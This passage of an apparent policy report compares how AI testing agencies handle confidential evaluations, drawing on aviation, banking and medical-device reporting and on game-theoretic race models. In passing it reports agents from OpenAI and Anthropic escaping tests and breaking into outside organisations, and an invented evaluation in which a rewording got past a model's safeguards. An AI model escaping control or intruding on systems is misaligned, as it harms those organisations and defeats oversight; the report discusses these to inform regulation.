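Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that an agency needs to act on confidential reports: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. They do not assume that governments already have these qualities, and they call the combination a new "muscle" that would take time and talent to develop. They also think that cyber and biological findings might go to different specialist agencies, so that one office would not have to understand everything.

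### Staff, money and powers

| Agency | Staff and money | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| US, CAISI | About $15 million this year, and less than a third of AISI's staff | Nothing, since developers take part voluntarily |
| UK, AISI | Roughly $80 to $90 million a year | Nothing, for the same reason |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, with 71 in two enforcement units | Documents, access to models, safeguards, withdrawal from sale |
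| California, Office of Emergency Services | A disaster agency with many other duties | Summaries and incident reports, but no access to models |

Two published comparisons of the American and British agencies' budgets give different ratios but imply similar funding for the British agency, AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American agency CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, but counts another $5 million for CAISI this year, half of a two-year government loan. That implies just under $90 million for AISI.

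The difference shows in what the two institutes find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, but AISI, the British institute, is clearly getting results without any power to compel developers.

Brussels, by contrast, has strong powers but too few people to use them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that over 40 of the AI Office's staff worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By August, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission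 expects about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027.

That would make about 111 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Filling the posts may be harder than paying for them. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and a policy researcher quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says the pool of European AI talent is very small.

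The California office's ability to assess a report depends on whether it has anyone who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one. Its total headcount doesn't show this, because most of its work concerns fires, floods and earthquakes. Only staff with a specific need may read the internal-use summaries, which protects the contents but also makes outside help harder to get. The office can receive a report but is much less well placed to check it, and SB 53 gives it no power to delay a model.

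### Who decides in Washington

CAISI has technical expertise, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the government's decision to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Transformer describes its technical staff, who include the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI also seems to have tested both models days before they were removed, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. The decision emerged from a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

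Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has no direct responsibility for AI testing, but Amazon dealt with him when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The government acted quickly and forcefully, though it is much less clear that it acted on the test results.

Leadership changes have not helped. In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI and almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still being brought on board, but Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, which people attributed partly to its dislike of Anthropic.

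Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent institute, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November, the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still had no permanent director.

The White House has also moved to supervise the testers more directly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISI officials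 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The October account, which came from a White House official, is consistent with theirs.

Supporters of the change say it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, since CAISI has been weak at getting decision-makers to listen. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it while CAISI's reports are on hold.

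A testing body can be close to political leaders without being compromised. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, but AISI continues to publish, so a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to explain a gap in its public series. CAISI lacks this protection and has no founding statute. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

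### The Commission's first cases

The EU's AI Office can go further than CAISI at almost every step. Christoph explains that the office can demand documents, then have independent experts evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and finally order safeguards or a recall. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

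The Commission had begun using these powers by early September 2026. It questioned selected developers, whom it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

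Officials who depend on goodwill get what a company chooses to send, which may not be enough. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not opened any by 6 December, and the decision could be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

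The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the regulator with the strongest powers would have little authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

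The process is also slow. OpenAI disclosed its attack in July, and five months passed without a formal case. An EU regulation in force since August, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets companies see the file and respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines them. This is fair to the companies but takes time. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later, a delay in which a frontier model may become obsolete.

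These cases also began with incidents that were already public. They show that the AI Office can follow up on such incidents, but not what it would do with an alarming result that only its own staff had read.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has the best-known system of confidential safety reports. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a landing clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

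The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details. The FAA promises not to use the reports to enforce its rules, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

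NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps reporters' identities secret but shares what they report. NASA alerts the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards, puts reports in a searchable public database after removing identifying details, and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. Pilots at any airline can now learn from a United pilot's narrow escape.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation yields useful information because people who see mistakes have a reason to report them and little reason to fear doing so. NASA has received more than two million reports. It is harder to know how many accidents they have prevented, because aviation became safer for many other reasons in the same decades. NASA does not verify most of what pilots write, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs.

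Much of this would transfer to AI, with engineers and testers filing the reports rather than a company's lawyers. The hard part would be keeping the reports anonymous. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain American aircraft, so almost any of them could have reported a confusing clearance, but a report that an agent had escaped from a test and attacked a site for sharing AI models would immediately identify OpenAI.

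A good reporting system does not guarantee a good decision. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed its flight-control software. The FAA alerted pilots to the hazard but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

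The estimate assumed a much larger fleet than was flying at the time, so the risk over a few months looked smaller than a reader might infer from the number. Still, airlines and foreign regulators had to judge the FAA's decision without the estimate. A congressional committee made the analysis public in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

### Secret ratings and public stress tests

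American bank supervisors keep some findings confidential and publish others. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on matters such as capital, management and exposure to market changes. The law forbids the bank to reveal the rating. Supervisors want managers to show them problems early, and they fear that depositors who learned of a bad rating would withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered.

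In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve added a public test. It estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a severe recession and published the results bank by bank. Ten banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Investors mostly found this reassuring, because the test seemed credible and the Treasury had promised to supply capital that the banks could not raise themselves. The Federal Reserve still publishes the results of stress tests of large banks.

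Europe also published bank stress test results in 2010, with less success. Only seven of 91 banks failed. The two largest Irish banks passed, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing a result that nobody believes can be worse than publishing nothing, because it also damages trust in later results.

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) concludes that publishing the results is worthwhile overall because it lets markets discipline banks, but it identifies several drawbacks. Banks may arrange their business to look good in the test. Creditors may overreact to a bad result, partly because each expects the others to. Publication can also stop banks from usefully insuring one another. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose $10 billion but not which one. They might agree to contribute $1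 billion each to cover the loss. Once published results identify the bank, the other nine have no reason to pay.

Only some of these drawbacks apply to AI. Developers do not insure one another against dangerous test results. Withdrawals weaken a bank, but losing customers does not make a model more dangerous. The strongest argument for keeping bank ratings secret therefore gives little support for keeping AI evaluations secret. The concern that firms will try to look good in the test applies fully, because developers can choose how hard they test a model.

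The Federal Reserve published the results of its bank stress tests but withheld much of the detail of the models that produced them. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024, arguing that they could not contest a test without seeing it, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models for comment. The stress tests suggest that a government can keep AI test questions secret and still publish the results, as long as it runs the same test on every company.

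Confidential supervision can also fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that the bank had 31 open safety and soundness findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had received and understood much of the relevant information, but had not made the bank fix its problems in time. Public disclosure might not have worked better. The bank was not yet subject to the published stress test, and the 2022 test assumed falling interest rates, whereas the bank failed because rates rose. Publishing the supervisors' findings could also have started the bank run earlier.

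### Staplers that failed in secret

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, ran a confidential system that failed less visibly. Manufacturers normally have to report malfunctions and injuries one by one, and the FDA puts the reports in a public database. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers of familiar devices send periodic summaries instead, to save both sides paperwork on problems the agency already understood. These summaries did not appear in the public database.

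Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public files since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds and blood vessels inside the body, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the non-public files contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen fewer than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

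The FDA sent surgeons a warning about staplers that same month. In June it released nearly six million records going back to 1999 and ended the programme. In 2021 it began requiring manufacturers of staplers for internal use to seek clearance before selling new ones. The agency may have been working on some of this before the story appeared, but the order of events suggests that exposure at least sped it up.

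The FDA received the reports but made the mistake of treating them as routine and not sharing them with surgeons, who could have noticed a pattern, changed their technique or bought a different brand. The files were obscure even within government. A former head of the agency told Kaiser Health News that he had not known about the programme.

NASA's system conceals who made an error but tells every pilot what went wrong. The FDA's system made the mistake of hiding the problem itself from the people who used the device. Summaries also lose detail that someone might need later, which is a risk for the American states whose laws rely on them.

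### What outsiders add

Supporters of publication argue that it gives an agency access to expertise it could never afford to hire. In the case of the stapler reports, for example, surgeons understood the device in use better than most officials could. Further review has also helped AI evaluations, as when the STREAM reviewers added a comparison with human experts that was missing from Google's results.

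The usual reply is that outsiders also bring noise and politics. VAERS, the American register of suspected vaccine injuries, is public and accepts reports from anyone. Campaigners have repeatedly presented its unverified reports of deaths after vaccination as deaths that vaccines caused. Officials then spend time correcting that false claim instead of looking for a real problem. A published list of AI incidents could cause similar trouble if readers treated every entry as a disaster.

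Unhelpful comments are a bigger problem when sorting them takes up more of an agency's staff time. Suppose an agency publishes an evaluation and receives 400 comments, of which 20 point out real mistakes. At half an hour each, reading all 400 takes 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. For a large agency, that time is well spent if one of the mistakes would have changed its verdict. For an office with two people who understand AI, it could delay the next evaluation.

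An agency can get some of the outside expertise that publication would bring while keeping a report confidential. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Sixty specialists could easily notice something that a unit of 40 had missed, and they can discuss material too dangerous to publish.

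A panel is still limited to people the Commission thought to invite. Its rules allow at most three members from any one country, which may exclude some of the best-qualified people because so many frontier developers are American. An agency also often doesn't know whose knowledge it will need. The FDA could have appointed a panel of surgeons, but only after realising that staplers were a problem.

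Goldstein and Sapra's paper also argues that publishing can reduce what supervisors learn from the market. Supervisors learn from the prices that investors set after doing their own research. If the supervisor announces its verdict first, investors may stop doing that research, and prices will then only reflect the supervisor's own opinion. Similarly, AISI could learn less from other evaluators if they stopped testing a model once it had published a result. The remedy would be to publish enough of the method, rather than only the verdict, for others to challenge it.

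Avoiding political fights is a weaker reason for secrecy than it sounds, at least in the United States, where the struggle over who controls CAISI continued after it stopped publishing. Publication gives politicians more to argue about, but it makes a finding harder to change quietly. A confidential panel can correct an agency that has misread a result, but if the agency reads the result correctly and then does nothing, the members can't tell anyone without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

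## How disclosure changes the race between developers and states

A developer's competitors also read its published evaluations. If they learn that a rival's new AI can break into well-defended networks, they may hurry to match it and skip some safety work. Governments may react to one another in the same way. Two papers use simplified mathematical models of a race to study when knowing a rival's strength makes a disaster more likely. The answer depends on how close the rivals are in the race, how hostile they are and how much luck decides the outcome.

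### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every level equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing one. The larger µ is, the more the teams tend to differ in skill and the less a team gains by lowering its safety level.

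A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They solve the race for n teams in three settings. In the table, x is the winner's skill, Δ is the skill gap between the top two teams, and k = en − e + 1.

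| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own skill | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k), if µ < k | kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's skill | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

The safety level Δ/e comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

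In an example race with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, team A has a skill of 1.2 and team B has a skill of 1.0. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both keep a safety level of 0.75, and A wins by 0.45 to 0.25 with a 25% risk of disaster. If each knows only its own skill, A keeps a safety level of 0.6 and B keeps 0.5, and A wins with a 40% risk. If both skills are public, A knows that B could score 1.0 by abandoning all precautions. A can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

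But if B's skill were 0.2, A could keep every precaution and still not lose. Publishing both skills would then cut the risk to zero, while A would still run a 40% risk if it knew only its own skill. Whether publicity helps therefore depends on what it reveals. Averaged over all the skills the teams might have, with µ still 1.5, the formulas give these risks:

| Race | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
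|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race is always safest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. A developer that tests its own AI learns something about its skill, whether or not it publishes the results. In the two-team race with full enmity, the risk doubles when each team learns its own skill, and publishing everyone's skill adds only two percentage points more. When enmity is lower, publishing makes the race slightly safer, because the runner-up gives up more readily. Having more competitors affects the risk more than either testing or publishing does.

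Publishing skill levels can matter much more when teams differ widely in skill. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 3, it doubles the risk from 15% to 30%. When skills are private, the winner takes large risks only if its own skill is low, which means the other team's skill is low too. If skills are public, even a very skilled leader takes large risks when another team is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that both teams have low skill falls faster than the chance that their skills are similar.

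### When luck decides more

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker of two states win by luck. The chance of winning depends on a state's lead, meaning its score minus its rival's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

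The two papers agree that states are never worse off when nobody knows anyone's skill. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, publishing both states' skills makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher. With the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% under both private and public knowledge, so the difference comes from luck. A leader with a close rival gains less from cutting corners when luck can undo the gain, and both states quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is still has a reason to take risks.

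Their historical example of close rivals is the space race. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. The launch of Sputnik changed that, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Public news can therefore speed up a trailing rival, though in this case the news was about a working satellite rather than an evaluation result.

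Another version of the race model fits AI better because the loser can also cause a disaster. Several companies release powerful AI, and any of them could do serious harm. In this version, each state takes fewer precautions because its own precautions prevent only part of the danger.

Nobody has measured µ, enmity or decisiveness for AI, so neither paper can show whether publishing a particular score would be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a new field to have low decisiveness and a technology that improves on an existing one to have high decisiveness. Today's AI has features of both. Followers regularly catch up, which suggests a small lead is rarely decisive. But if a company could use its AI to speed up its own research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Publishing capability scores would become riskier as that point approached.

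### How far behind the followers are

Rival developers already know a lot about each other because anyone can test a released model, so they do not need one another's safety reports to know that the race is close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a general index of ability run by the research group Epoch AI, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

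Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags were similar, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

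The gap seems longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in October. The two studies used different tests and models, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened.

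Tests with public questions can make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference. A leader that trusted the public figures would overestimate its rivals, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race it would take more risk. If A led B by 0.4 but believed its lead was 0.2, it would run an 80% risk of disaster instead of 60%. An institute that keeps its questions secret could correct this mistake, but only if the leader sees its results.

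Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders cannot measure that part of a laboratory's lead unless the laboratory publishes results for an unreleased model.

### A rival's ability and a rival's care

In both papers, the secret is a team's skill. An evaluation result can also show how careful a developer is, for example how well its safeguards work and whether it delayed a release to repair them. Rivals may react very differently to news about a developer's care than to news about its skill.

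| | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Rivals can mostly measure the ability themselves | Rivals learn how far ahead the developer is, and may rush |
| Safety results | Rivals can compare safeguards and copy good ones | Rivals learn whether the developer is taking time over precautions |

Publishing capability results for a released model does little to intensify the race, because rivals can test the model themselves. The results reveal more when testers have switched off safeguards that rivals cannot, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but rivals could already have estimated those capabilities fairly well from ordinary hacking and programming benchmarks. Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive. OpenAI's early warning that Astra might have "Critical" cyber ability could have made competitors hurry, although they already had strong commercial reasons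 to.

California's rules roughly follow this division, but the confidentiality of internal-use summaries also covers any evidence of care.

Information about a model's safeguards is hard to separate completely from information about its capabilities. A developer that announces new safeguards against biological misuse also suggests that its model needs them. It could reveal less by describing the safeguards it applies to every new model, or by reporting how long testing took without giving the scores.

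### Restraint that rivals can see

Rival developers could slow down together if they had evidence that the others were being careful. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, and that secrecy can undermine the trust this requires. A small extension of their race model shows what published safety results could contribute.

Suppose A and B again have skills of 1.2 and 1.0, but enmity falls to 0.5. With both skills public, A keeps a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%, and the outcome is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. Both would do better if they promised to keep full safety. A would still win, the risk would be zero, and the outcome would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B.

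However, B could cheat by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 while A kept its promise. B would then win and get almost 0.8. If A noticed in time, the two would go back to the original race, where B gets only 0.2. B therefore does better by keeping its promise if A has a more than 50% chance of noticing in time.

Safety reports help rivals decide whether to slow down only if they come out early enough and readers can believe them. Google's fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published about three months after the release, would have been too late for that decision. A developer's summary of its own safeguards would not be much better, because rivals might not believe it. Between two rivals, confidential checks by an inspector both trust might be enough. With five or six developers and no such inspector, publication is simpler, because each can see what the others are doing. Publication may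 also avoid a legal problem, since competition law can stop companies from agreeing to delay their products but does not stop one from reading another's report and deciding to take more time.

Published results can also show that a rival is not being careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biological tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous requests in the test. An American executive might reasonably conclude that slowing down would only help a less careful competitor. But refusals are a poor measure of how careful an open-weight developer is, because users can often remove them.

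Restraint between the United States and China is harder for other reasons too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state tends to hold off on using a risky technology until it catches up, if the state is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. China's AI companies are very capable, so this finding gives reason to expect restraint only if hostility stays moderate. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range.

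Published evaluations could help the two governments judge that gap, but they could not show whether either was secretly training something more powerful. A published American score might persuade Beijing to spend more on AI, but China's supply of chips limits how fast it can respond. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

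### Whether confidential review protects the largest companies

In the coalition's letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned that sharing the testing framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and lead to regulatory capture, where an agency serves the firms it oversees. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left those developers out when they previewed the framework. Companies that know the tests can plan their releases around requirements that newcomers have to guess.

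Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not affect Meta and SpaceX. American open-weight models are exempt, so Amazon's Ergo would apparently not need review.

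The government's interventions have also affected the leading developers. In June it forced Anthropic's Fable off the market, and OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

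The size of the leads makes this plausible. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the American model it matched when its developer released it in November. A government review that delayed the American model by 30 days, the maximum period of early access under the June order, would have removed almost half of that lead. A large company would be unlikely to choose such a review as protection from competition.

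Secrecy about the rules still does some harm. Ramkumar's sources said that companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covered and who could see it. This uncertainty would most hurt a smaller company about to release its first very capable closed model, because it has fewer lawyers and contacts in Washington. Publishing the criteria would solve most of the problem.

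Confidential results could favour large developers in another way. Under the contributors-only scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, a newcomer with few evaluations to offer might not hear about a safeguard weakness that all its larger rivals had already fixed. The scheme could avoid this by giving small developers urgent warnings without asking for anything in return.

### What secrecy hides from hostile states

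Officials may also want to stop hostile governments from learning what American AI can do. For released models, keeping evaluation results confidential does little to prevent this, because a foreign intelligence service can open an account and run its own tests. It also has increasingly capable tools of its own. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

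Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious users, and attributes the same view to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That view goes a little too far. AISI and Barry both measured a gap of several months, and a state that could hide its best methods for that long would have a real advantage.

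Confidentiality matters most before a model is released. A hostile government could learn from a high score which company to spy on and decide that stealing the model was worth the risk. But a similar model may be free to download within months, and AISI describes that interval as time for defenders to prepare. If the interval is four to seven months, an agency that kept a warning secret for two months would use up 29% to 50% of it. The agency could warn selected defenders privately, but not every hospital and small business.

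Secrecy can also lead a rival to overestimate a threat and race against it, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the long-range missiles of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

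## Arrangements between full secrecy and full publication

A developer can give different audiences different amounts of detail about an evaluation, redact parts of a report, delay publication until it has fixed a fault, or let outsiders read all the evidence and publish their conclusions. In each arrangement, someone decides what the public will not see. How far people can trust the arrangement depends largely on who decides and whether anyone can overrule them.

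### Sorting details by audience

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological evaluations have three audiences. Some details are for the public; others are for "trusted networks", such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers; and the most sensitive are only for people responsible for guarding against the model's risks. A detail reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm.

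The table applies them to the invented evaluation of laboratory help.

| Detail of the invented evaluation | Usual audience | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the field and the use of a trial | Public | Wording that points to a particular threat |
| The 100 novices' background | Public | A result sensitive enough to keep the description vague |
| The model's name | Public | A serious weakness in a model not yet released |
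| One sample problem, such as the stalled yeast culture | Public | A hazardous problem |
| The conclusion, and the scores of 55% and 30% | Public | A model that crosses the threshold |
| The weaknesses of the study | Public | Nothing listed |
| Where exactly novices get stuck, and who might exploit that | Trusted networks | A very severe threat, which stays mostly private |
| The tools and prompts that brought out the model's best | Trusted networks | A broad description, such as hours spent, which can be public |
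| The unpublished problems and answers | Developer, evaluators and security agencies | A need to share them with other evaluators |
| The rewording that beat the safeguards | Developer, evaluators and security agencies | A repair, or a set period |

The hypothetical model crossed its threshold, so the developer could publish an overall risk level and keep most of the rest private. Readers would not learn that the gain was 25 points against a limit of 20. Withholding those figures would be hard to justify on security grounds, because the Frontier Model Forum says that publishing how human participants performed probably adds little risk.

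The safeguard results could mislead the public even if the developer followed the tiers exactly. The tiers make the level of risk after safeguards public, so the developer could report that the model answered only 4 of 100 forbidden requests. But they restrict the news that someone can get round a model's safeguards to trusted networks, and even those networks would not learn which model it was. The public would therefore not learn that the model answered 35 of the requests when its safeguards were bypassed. A developer that has to withhold the worse figure should not publish the better one without a warning.

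Under the Forum's scheme, the people who run the test choose the tier, and nobody else can change it. A vetted researcher who thinks the public should see a result can argue with the developer but cannot publish the result.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to challenge researchers' choices about what to disclose. Researchers who submitted a paper claiming that a frontier model was safe enough would list each claim and request a tier for its evidence. Ordinary reviewers would check that the tier suited the claim. A confidential panel would examine any evidence the researchers wanted to keep from the public, and could decide that it was not sensitive enough to withhold.

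### Blacking out parts of a report

Redaction removes specified details from a complete document. California's SB 53 allows it where necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

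A developer may not redact a result just because it is embarrassing. The hypothetical developer could redact the rewording on grounds of public safety, but to remove the 25-point gain it would probably have to argue that the figure was a trade secret. It would decide for itself whether the figure qualified. The attorney general could demand the original and challenge the redaction in court, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

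A developer can also avoid the redaction clause by leaving a result out. SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, so a developer that never mentions the 25-point gain has not redacted anything. The clause therefore does not require it to justify the omission or keep the figure, and readers cannot see that anything is missing, as they could with a redaction.

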